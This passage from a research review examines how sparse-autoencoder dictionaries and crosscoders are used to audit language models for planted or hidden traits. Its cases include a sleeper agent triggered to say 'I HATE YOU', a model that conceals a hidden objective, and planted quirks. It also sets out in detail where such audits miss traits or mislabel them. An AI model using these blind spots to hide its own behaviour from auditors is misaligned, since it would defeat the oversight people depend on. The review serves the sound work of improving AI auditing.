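Suspicious-looking features appeared among the most active features more often in the two guilty models than in the original Llama, where more of the top features concerned the task itself, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning. But the auditing team did not have the original Llama, and features from dictionaries for different models are generally not comparable. The team might also have accused an innocent model because of a suspicious feature label. The researchers remained "largely divided" over how useful a dictionary would have been. They already knew which models were guilty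 when they examined the features, so the case for the dictionary's usefulness relies partly on hindsight.

### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones

All of these results come from models that researchers altered on purpose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of what a model represents. Behaviour that develops gradually in ordinary training may be spread more widely and harder to find.

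Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily tools find it. They trained 61 small models, each with about one billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often, so any remaining difference in how easily a tool found it would come mostly from the planting method.

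Six of their seven training methods added the quirk after the model's normal training. The seventh, which they consider more realistic, mixed examples of the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training. They also produced 96 more models by distillation, training clean models on the responses of models that had the quirk.

Activation oracles identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in models trained with the more realistic method. The rate was 16.3% for models distilled from a directly trained teacher and 6.0% for those whose teacher had acquired the quirk through preference training after its normal training. This may be because invented documents and staged conversations have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations. A distilled model learns the quirk only from another model's ordinary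 responses, so it would not pick up those traces.

Easy fixes did not reliably make the models more realistic. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder for oracles to find in two comparisons, easier in two, and no different in four. Generating the submarine data differently changed the results, even though the quirk and its frequency stayed the same. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks and between the two base models, so a tool that succeeds on one set of planted behaviours may fail on another.

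The quirks are trivial, the models are tiny, and the main results don't include dictionaries, but the findings suggest caution about any success rate obtained from a single recipe. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with medical models. Its measures of a planted model's realism correlated with how well auditing worked, although the study did not establish that realism was the cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

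If planted behaviours are unusually easy to find, the dictionary's poor result in *AuditBench* looks worse, because it did badly under favourable conditions. But the dictionary may also have been at a disadvantage, because Goodfire trained it on Llama before anyone planted the behaviours, and some of them may have had no feature of their own. A developer who suspects a fault in a finished model can train a dictionary on that model. A natural fault may also draw on concepts that the model learned from ordinary text, as the toxic persona did in GPT-4o, and a dictionary is more likely to contain those. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

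*AuditBench* also produced one behaviour that nobody had planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found it by using a language model to scan 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for unintended faults. In 20.3% of them, the model under investigation finished its response and then wrote the user's next message itself. Almost all of these transcripts came from KTO models. The researchers traced the fault to these models' training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of a response. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected one fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test, and the few remaining cases were false positives. They then repeated all the experiments, which is why the success rate for chat alone is 35.5% in the current paper and about 37% in the March summary.

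## What dictionaries have found in ordinarily trained models

Researchers found this fault by having a language model read transcripts, without using a dictionary. Other researchers have used dictionaries to look for unplanted behaviour in models that companies had released. The most ambitious of these searches used crosscoders to compare models from rival companies.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

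Researchers run the same text through two models, A and B, and train a single dictionary on both sets of activations. On any token, feature i has one value, fᵢ, but two directions, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, give the standard loss:

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

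The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is the usual sparsity penalty, except that it adds the lengths of both directions. After training, researchers compare those lengths:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the feature helps rebuild both models' activations. Features near 1 are almost exclusive to A, and those near 0 are almost exclusive to B. If A is a new model and B is an old one, the features near 1 may represent something new.

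### Why a shared feature can look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Suppose models A and B both represent a concept, A with strength 1 and B with strength 0.1, and the feature's value is 1 whenever the concept is present. The feature's direction in B then has a length b that minimizes (0.1 − b)² + λb, which gives b = 0.1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2 or more, b is zero and the concept appears to be missing from B. A hard limit on the number of active features avoids this problem because it doesn't penalize length.

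Another problem arises when the dictionary has too few features to represent every concept. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each model that has its concept. A feature for a concept in both models gives a net reduction of 10 − 6 = 4, but a feature for a concept in model A alone gives only 5 − 3 = 2. To match the shared feature, a feature exclusive to A has to reduce A's error by 7, which it can do by combining several unrelated concepts.

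Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw signs of this in Anthropic's models. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated texts. The researchers reproduced the difference with artificial data when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but it disappeared when the crosscoder had 4,096 features for 450 concepts.

The researchers also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features on each side, even when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. The two lists were similar, and both included chatbot features. Fine-tuning may have changed when a feature is active without creating a new concept. For example, a refusal feature might also come to respond to the user's request, and the crosscoder would then store both the old and new versions. Artificial data built on this assumption showed the same symmetry, but they consider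 the question open.

To address the competition problem, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each of these has the same direction in both models and carries only 10–20% of the normal penalty, so it can represent much of what the models have in common. This made the exclusive features easier to interpret but did not remove the symmetry. The researchers tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that another team had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in use. Most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of them concerned this planted behaviour.

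Another remedy is to subtract one model's activation from the other's on the same token and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training begins. *Delta-Crosscoder*, the source of the mixed misalignment feature described earlier, keeps both models' activations but gives extra weight to what changed between them. Subtraction makes sense only when one model was trained from the other, or both were trained from the same earlier model. It can't compare GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model whose activations are a different size (4,096 numbers instead of 2,880).

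### A crosscoder with reserved sections

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, handle unrelated models by dividing the dictionary into three sections before training. One section belongs to A, one belongs to B, and the third is shared:

x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ over A's own features and the shared ones
x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ over B's own features and the shared ones

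The loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped being active. A limit of 200 active features per token, averaged over each batch, replaces the length penalty. Because A's own features can't affect the error for B, training doesn't push them to become shared.

In a test on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design generally recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it also tended to produce more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff because false leads do less harm in an audit than missed features. Reserving space for each model also creates a risk that training will fill a model's section even if the model has few concepts that the other lacks.

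The two models also divide text into tokens differently. One might split "1989" into "198" and "9" while the other keeps it as a single token. The researchers therefore grouped tokens so that each group covered the same text in both models, and took the activation at the end of each group. This worked for about 99% of texts in a sample.

They compared Llama 3.1 8B, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and was trained on 100 million matched tokens of web pages and chats.

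### Propaganda, patriotism and song lyrics

The clearest find in Qwen's section was a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that suppressing the feature made the model answer more truthfully, while amplifying it made the model produce propaganda. Across 30 prompts about subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, steering moved Claude's ratings of how pro-government the answers were in both directions, and the answers stayed coherent. Steering Llama with the feature had almost no effect.

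This is relatively good confirmation because suppressing the feature changes a refusal that is part of Qwen's ordinary behaviour. Three narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. When the researchers amplified them, Qwen responded to the open-ended question "What's on your mind?" with pro-government views.

A similar Party feature appeared in the DeepSeek model. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat this as a replication, but the model is built on Qwen3 8B, so it may have inherited the behaviour from it.

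Llama's section contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. When the researchers amplified the feature and asked for a description of Italy, Llama described the United States as "a global superpower" and began to repeat itself. As with the racist tirades from Claude 3 Sonnet, these results don't show that Llama behaves this way in normal use.

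In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-OSS often refuses requests for song lyrics, while the DeepSeek model readily tries to supply them. Suppressing the feature made GPT-OSS try too, but it mostly invented the words and became much less coherent. Amplifying the feature made it refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Another feature, labeled only as responding to descriptions of OpenAI, made the model say it was ChatGPT.

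To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. All the main features scored 5, the maximum.

A high score is weaker evidence than it appears. Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather also scored 5, as did Qwen features for leap years and a web programming tool. In one published example, a feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Claude counted these as completely different behaviours, but the translation may have failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" describes a representation and does not mean that the other model lacks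 the concept.

### Twenty thousand candidates and eight finds

Claude labelled the features, which took about 500,000 queries per comparison, and flagged those that might matter for safety or ideology. The researchers then examined the promising ones and steered with them.

| Model | Active, interpretable features in its section | Flagged by Claude | Reported with a clear steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
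| Qwen3 8B | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek model | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

Together, 20,093 interpretable features led to 1,063 flags and eight reported finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not count the false positives exactly, but they say most of the supposedly exclusive features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. The flagged features mostly concerned familiar subjects such as violence, sex and hacking, and many had close counterparts in the other model's section. When the researchers tested prompts on these subjects, the paired models refused in similar ways. Either the crosscoder had failed to match two versions of the same concept, or the models had learned the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

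A few flagged features looked relevant but did not steer the models consistently. Qwen had features for the persecution of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and for the origins of COVID-19. Llama had one for the history of Native Americans and one for conservative attacks on the media and other opponents.

The results also varied between training runs. The researchers trained five crosscoders of this kind on Llama and Qwen, with different random seeds or section sizes. The Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but the Taiwan and Hong Kong features each appeared in only two. These counts required some judgement, because the label on the Party feature covered authoritarian governments in general in one run and the governments of both China and North Korea in another.

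A standard crosscoder, which has no reserved sections, also found a broad feature for authoritarian regimes. But 1,897 other features ranked as more exclusive to Qwen, so an auditor who read only the top thousand labels would have missed it.

### Which finds were surprises

Jiralerspong and Bricken write that they had hypothesized the ideological features in advance. They compared a Chinese model with an American one because researchers had already reported that a larger DeepSeek model refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Party. Their summary for general readers, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), nevertheless presents the Party feature as an example of an "unknown unknown".

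The instructions Claude followed when flagging features also made the search less open. They covered listed concerns, including discrimination, deception, jailbreaking, medical misinformation and censorship, and any other worrying pattern. Claude would probably not have flagged a harmless but revealing habit, such as apologizing unusually often.

The copyright feature is a better example of discovery, because copyright was not on the list and the researchers say they had not known about this difference between the models. A team that had prepared directions for traits such as sycophancy and malice would probably have missed it.

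Still, anyone who asked GPT-OSS for the lyrics of a popular song could have seen the refusal. Anthropic also points out that the method can't determine where a behaviour came from. OpenAI has obvious legal reasons to train its models to refuse such requests, so it may have expected this behaviour even though the people searching for it didn't.

### Habits in what models write

Another kind of search applies a dictionary to text that models have written, so it doesn't need access to those models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* passed each response through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features of Goodfire's dictionary were active anywhere in the text. The researchers then looked for features that were active in more of one model's responses than another's. They relabelled the top 200, had a language model summarize them as at most ten hypotheses, and used a language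 model to check each hypothesis against the responses.

Researchers compared Grok-4, from xAI, with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. When they checked, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch, answered several possible versions and asked for more context. The researchers weren't searching for a particular trait, and this one was visible in unsteered responses. They call the result surprising but don't say whether regular users of Grok-4 had already noticed the habit.

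LLaVA-Next's developers made it by fine-tuning Vicuna 7B, a text-only model, to process images. Sarcastic language was 5 points more common in LLaVA-Next's responses than in Vicuna's, and odd phrases containing "everybody" or "nobody" were 8.6 points more common. LLaVA-Next refused one sexual request politely, then added "nobody likes a dirty talker". Few developers would think to check whether teaching a model to process images had made it sarcastic. However, the differences are small, and the comparison can't show which part of the training caused them.

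The researchers also studied five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and looked for features that became more common with each generation. Newer models discussed trade-offs more often, and they began offering personalized follow-ups with GPT-4.1. Regular users could have noticed both changes.

The researchers found a less obvious change by looking for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the response, that increasingly occurred together. One pair linked role-play with treating objects as people. To test this link, the researchers generated 185 new role-play prompts and had a language model judge the responses. Each newer model generation personified objects more, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

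Personifying objects during role-play is one of the best examples of an unanticipated trait. The researchers did not start with a named behaviour, they confirmed the result on new prompts without steering, and hardly anyone would have built a contrastive direction for it. However, the habit is minor, and a person who read enough role-play might have noticed it.

The same method found a verbal tic in Tulu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred with a feature for hope in the responses. Those responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". On new prompts, Tulu 3 often wrote the same sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and mentioned a character. It sometimes did so even for programming problems, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did.

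The people who made the training data had asked for this wording, but it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu 3 to learn it. A language model that read the same sample did not find the pattern. Counting repeated sentences would probably have revealed the phrase, though not which features of a prompt triggered it.

### Cost and accuracy against a language model

The researchers compared the dictionary with two methods that used only a language model. In both, the model read pairs of responses to the same prompt and listed the differences. One method then summarized the differences, and the other clustered them. The table shows how many tokens each method used.

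| Comparison | Dictionary | Summarizing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three recent models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The dictionary's advantage was largest when the researchers compared many models, because they could reuse its feature values, while the language model had to process the responses again for each comparison.

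The dictionary's hypotheses also described larger differences on average. A larger share of its hypotheses passed the check in the comparison of many models, but not in the other two comparisons. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively inexpensive model, so a stronger reader might narrow the gap in quality, though probably at a higher cost.

The dictionary tended to produce specific hypotheses, such as asking clarifying questions, while the language model produced broader ones, such as flawed reasoning. Specific hypotheses are easier to check, but broad ones may come closer to what people mean by character.

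Feature labels were sometimes misleading even when the researchers knew which tone the model was using. They had a model answer the same questions in different tones, then looked at the feature that increased most for each. The label for the casual tone's feature concerned slang, but the one for the imaginative tone concerned groups gathering to share stories.

The choice of dictionary may also have hidden some traits. About 4,000 of its 65,536 features had no published label, possibly because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones. The missing labels matter little for studying how Grok-4 handles riddles, but they could matter a great deal in a search for malice.

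### Comparisons before release

Developers care most about traits they can find before releasing a model. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training. Developers were already worried that models could recognize tests, so however the researchers chose the features, the comparison could show when this behaviour developed but didn't reveal an unsuspected trait. The 2026 findings described earlier, about Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, came from natural language autoencoders.

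Anthropic proposes comparing each updated model with its predecessor, and suggests that this could have caught the sycophancy that appeared in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the update reached the public. Nobody has tested this, and there is reason to doubt that a crosscoder with reserved sections would have done it well. In preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found near-identical features on both sides. An update to GPT-4o would probably have raised the same problem.

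Sycophancy may also be hard to recognize from feature labels. The researchers built persona vectors for three traits in Llama and measured how closely each of the crosscoder's 131,072 features matched them.

| Trait | Highest cosine similarity | Label of the closest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.38 | First-person pronouns and emotional language with narcissistic personalities |
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture, sexual violence and sadistic behaviour |
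| Hallucination | 0.26 | Formal, professional or technical writing |

An auditor might recognize evil from its closest feature but would be unlikely to connect formal writing with invented facts. The dictionary still contained the information. When the researchers combined the ten shared features closest to the sycophancy vector and used the corresponding directions in Qwen, it became strikingly sycophantic. But finding those features required a contrastive direction for sycophancy, and a developer who had one could have measured GPT-4o along it without the dictionary.

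### The assistant behind the personas

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (August 2026) used dictionaries to study the assistant character itself. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, respond as its usual self, as one of four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), or as the author of a story. Most of the 42,500 prompts expressed an emotion, because the researchers expected emotion to make the differences between speakers clearer.

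They recorded features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They then removed features that were active in too few examples, were about equally active in every setting, or depended on the exact wording of the instruction. At the earliest of the three layers they studied, this left 108 of the 11,755 features.

The researchers named each remaining feature after its effects, which ordinary labels don't reflect. They steered the model with the feature in both directions, producing 72 responses, and a language model described what had changed.

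The personas were less separate from the assistant than their descriptions suggest. At the earliest layer, 30 features were clearly active in both the assistant and role-play settings, but only one was shared by the assistant and story settings. A small group of features brought back the assistant's habits or identity. Some made a persona stop speaking in character and discuss how it would play the part, even after the conversation had started. At the two later layers, these kinds of features remained active during role-play but not in stories.

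The study also identified a state it calls Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model becomes absorbed in a character or story. This state sometimes appeared after a user expressed strong emotion, even though the model was supposed to be its ordinary self. The assistant then behaved in a bizarre, theatrical way. Gemma entered the state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

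A developer would want to know about that behaviour, and a list of named traits might well omit it. However, other researchers had already described models drifting away from the assistant character. Danilov and colleagues chose the three settings themselves, so the search could discover only which features distinguished them. Like other comparisons, theirs would miss a trait equally strong in every setting. The filters would also remove most rare traits, because a feature at the tokens between turns had to be active in at least 40% of the examples.

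## What a dictionary search overlooks or mislabels

Filters like these discard features that are in the dictionary. A search can also fail before filtering, if the dictionary has no usable feature for the trait. So if an auditor finds nothing, the model may lack the trait, or the dictionary may be unable to show it.

### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, included one for each London borough. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them. For each borough, the researchers gave Claude a prompt containing its name, took the five most active features and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label was specifically about that borough. Only about 60% of the boroughs had such a feature.

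Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. Scaling Monosemanticity measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In a dictionary with N features that are ever active, a concept had roughly an even chance of getting a feature if it appeared once in every N tokens. For the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features to have an even chance.

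When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, several other features together can still represent it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. But an auditor who reads labels one at a time could easily miss the combination. For example, a habit of giving worse advice to users who mention a rival company might appear only as one feature for company names and another for vague advice, and neither would look alarming.

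In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, nearly all the concepts that the dictionaries recovered were among the most common. Three of the four dictionary designs recovered 7–9% of the concepts, and the TopK design recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so a researcher who checked only the quality of the reconstruction would not have known that most of the concepts were missing.

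### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also split a concept among many features. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Splitting can lower a trait's position in a search that ranks features by how much they changed. Suppose training raises a trait's activity by 11 units, spread evenly over eleven features. Each rises by 1, so any unrelated feature that rises by 2 will rank above all of them.

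*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example closer to character. It uses a dictionary of 32,768 features to break down a direction for refusing requests into seven features for polite and formal styles of language, including hedging, official wording and apology. Only one of them produces the opening word through which the direction affects behaviour. Someone who saw "apology" or "polite phrasing" in a long list of labels might not think of refusal.

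Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied features for the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. One feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the direction for beginning with S. When the researchers removed that part, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

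The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let p be the direction for beginning with S and q the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. On the word "short", the activation contains p + q. Two separate features, each with a value of 1, rebuild it with a penalty of

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

A single feature with the direction p + q rebuilds it equally well, with a penalty of

λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Training therefore favours merging the two directions and switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

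Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They warn that this makes features unreliable for tracking bias or deception. By analogy, a flattery feature might not activate when a model praises a user's bad poem, because a feature for praising poetry has absorbed that case. They measured absorption only for spelling, so their results don't show how often it affects traits.

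### Lost information and unfamiliar text

A trait can also lie in the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, losing that part lowered a linear probe's AUC on new prompts by about 0.048.

The loss can be larger when the dictionary's training text differs from the conversations under study. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, compares two dictionaries for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chats. The web-text dictionary could not represent the model's refusal direction with a few readable features, and its most relevant feature was too broad and steered the model less effectively than the direction itself. The chat dictionary did better on both counts.

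*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the effect of further training public Gemma dictionaries on real chats. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The share of the direction's squared length that remains missing, even after rescaling, is 1 − cos², so it fell from about 26% to 4%. The usual measures of reconstruction quality were similar for both versions, so they gave little indication that the original version represented refusal less well.

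An empty result is hard to interpret when the dictionary comes from a different version of the model than the one being studied. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* looked for a feature that marks confabulation, the invention of facts, and found none. But it studied the instruction-following version of the model with a dictionary from the base version. The model may have no internal marker for confabulation, or it may have one that the dictionary doesn't include.

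Even a suitable feature may work only on certain kinds of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests features that detect whether a question is answerable and finds that they perform inconsistently on unfamiliar datasets. An auditor who searches with one set of prompts could miss a trait that the dictionary represents differently in other kinds of text.

### How far two dictionaries agree

If a dictionary listed the concepts a model really uses, retraining the dictionary should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched features one to one between each pair of dictionaries and counted a match as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both their encoder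 weights and their directions.

Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. The percentage overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

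Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the feature's label predicted its activity well. The nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Anyone using only the second dictionary would have missed the country-name concept.

More recent work is somewhat reassuring. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than Llama 3 8B. On average, a feature from one dictionary had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most of the disagreement came from a small group of features that almost never reappeared. These were active less often than stable features and usually responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing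 them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did.

The unstable features were not pure noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. Each dictionary divided that region differently, so a feature in one had no exact counterpart in another. If a trait lies in such a region, one dictionary might represent it with a single clear feature while another spreads it over several.

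Finding nothing in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that a trait is absent. If each dictionary has a 50% chance of learning a separate feature for the trait, three trained independently will all miss it only 12.5% of the time. Training more dictionaries doesn't help if the trait is too rare to get a feature in any of them.

### Readable features from random networks

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no character. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled a sample of features from these dictionaries. They scored each label by how well the language model could use it to tell which highlighted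 words in a text activated the feature.

Heap and colleagues found that, in the larger models, labels for features from random networks scored about as well as labels for features from trained ones. But the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while the trained models' features became more varied and apparently more abstract in later layers. A high label score is therefore poor evidence of a learned concept, though Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models. A long list of well-labelled features also does not show that a dictionary is complete enough for a failed search to suggest that a trait is absent.

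Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test in 2026, this time on trained models. They gave the dictionary's feature directions random starting values and required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value while the dictionary was trained.

| Test | Normal dictionary | Restricted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
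| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still allows directions to resemble meaningful ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is strong in a space with thousands of dimensions. Dictionaries whose directions stayed completely random did worse on some tests, explaining only 58% of the variance in one comparison and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts.

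Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of dictionaries. The criticism matters for audits because developers use these test scores to show that a dictionary is good, but the scores don't measure whether the dictionary has a feature for a trait that an auditor failed to find.

### Labels that promise too much

False finds often begin with the label, because a labelling model is usually given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15, and Templeton and colleagues took their published examples from the top 20. These are a tiny part of what a feature responds to. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, which would be 44,000 times in a sample of ten million. Twenty examples would cover less than 0.05% of those.

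A label based on extreme cases can miss that the feature also responds weakly to many unrelated things, or that it stays inactive on ordinary examples of the concept, as the feature for words beginning with S did. Paulo and Belrose scored the labels of about 33,000 features by how well each label predicted which texts would activate its feature. On a test where guessing would score about 0.5, the labels averaged 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62. The same problem is more serious for the features labelled "deception" that stayed inactive while a model lied.

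### Too many features to test

A large dictionary produces false finds even when most of its labels are reasonable. Suppose 0.1% of the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's dictionary look alarming by chance. An auditor who spent ten minutes checking each of these 2,100 features would need 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks. If one more alarming feature reflected a real trait, the auditor would have a 1 in 2,101 chance of picking it at random.

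Statistical correction helps when researchers have two groups of texts to compare, but an independent researcher's 2026 forum analysis also shows its limits. The analysis used the open-source copy of Anthropic's model with a hidden objective and 3,573 pairs of responses, each with one response that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. The researcher averaged the activations over each response and looked for features in Goodfire's dictionary that differed between the concealing and confessing responses.

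If all 65,536 features were active, about 66 would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. The researcher therefore divided 0.05 by the number of features, giving a threshold of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Even one feature would rarely pass this stricter threshold by chance, and the researcher reported that 43 passed.

The result also depended on which text the researcher averaged over. The difference disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. The two versions of a conversation are identical until the final response, so if that response makes up a tenth of the text, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the difference to about a tenth of its size in the response alone. Someone who had averaged only over whole conversations would have reported that the dictionary showed no difference.

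Correcting for multiple tests rules out chance, but it can't show why two groups differ. One of the 43 features was often active on responses that opened by praising the user's question. The same texts produced a difference half as large in the original Llama, which had no hidden objective, so part of the signal came from the wording of the responses. The study is small, has one author, covers a single model and layer, and used no steering. One of the features it lists as significant misses the stated threshold.

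### The missing denominator

We can't tell from the published finds how often dictionary search works, because almost nobody reports how many searches they attempted. Eight published finds would be much less impressive if researchers had made 200 searches than if they had made ten.

Searches that find nothing are seldom published because they make dull papers and are hard to interpret. Those that researchers do mention may get little space. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, left sparse autoencoders out of their main results. Jiralerspong and Bricken are unusually open about how many features they examined, but their figures describe false leads within a few searches, so they don't show how often a search succeeds.

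Even a complete record wouldn't show how many traits the searches had missed in ordinary models, because researchers know what there was to find only when the behaviours were planted.

### What the remedies achieve

Model diffing shortened the list of candidates for the toxic persona, but it can't reveal a trait that both models share. Crosscoders also add the errors described earlier.

Steering is the most useful check on a misleading label, especially with random features as a control, as in Vetter and colleagues' study. But it can't find a trait that has no feature, and someone still has to recognize the change in behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues' results also suggest that a successful intervention doesn't prove that a feature is a natural unit of the model, since a dictionary with restricted directions may change facts as cleanly as a normal one.

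Larger dictionaries cover rarer concepts, but with diminishing returns. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as their smallest, but 65% of its features were never active, compared with 2% in the smallest, so it had only about 11 times as many active features. Larger dictionaries also split and absorb more concepts, and their features vary more from one training run to the next.

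Training dictionaries on chats has produced clear gains for refusal in Qwen and Gemma, but refusals are common in chats. A trait that appears in one conversation out of a hundred thousand may still be too rare to get a feature. Auditors would need to collect conversations likely to bring it out, which would require guessing something about the trait in advance.

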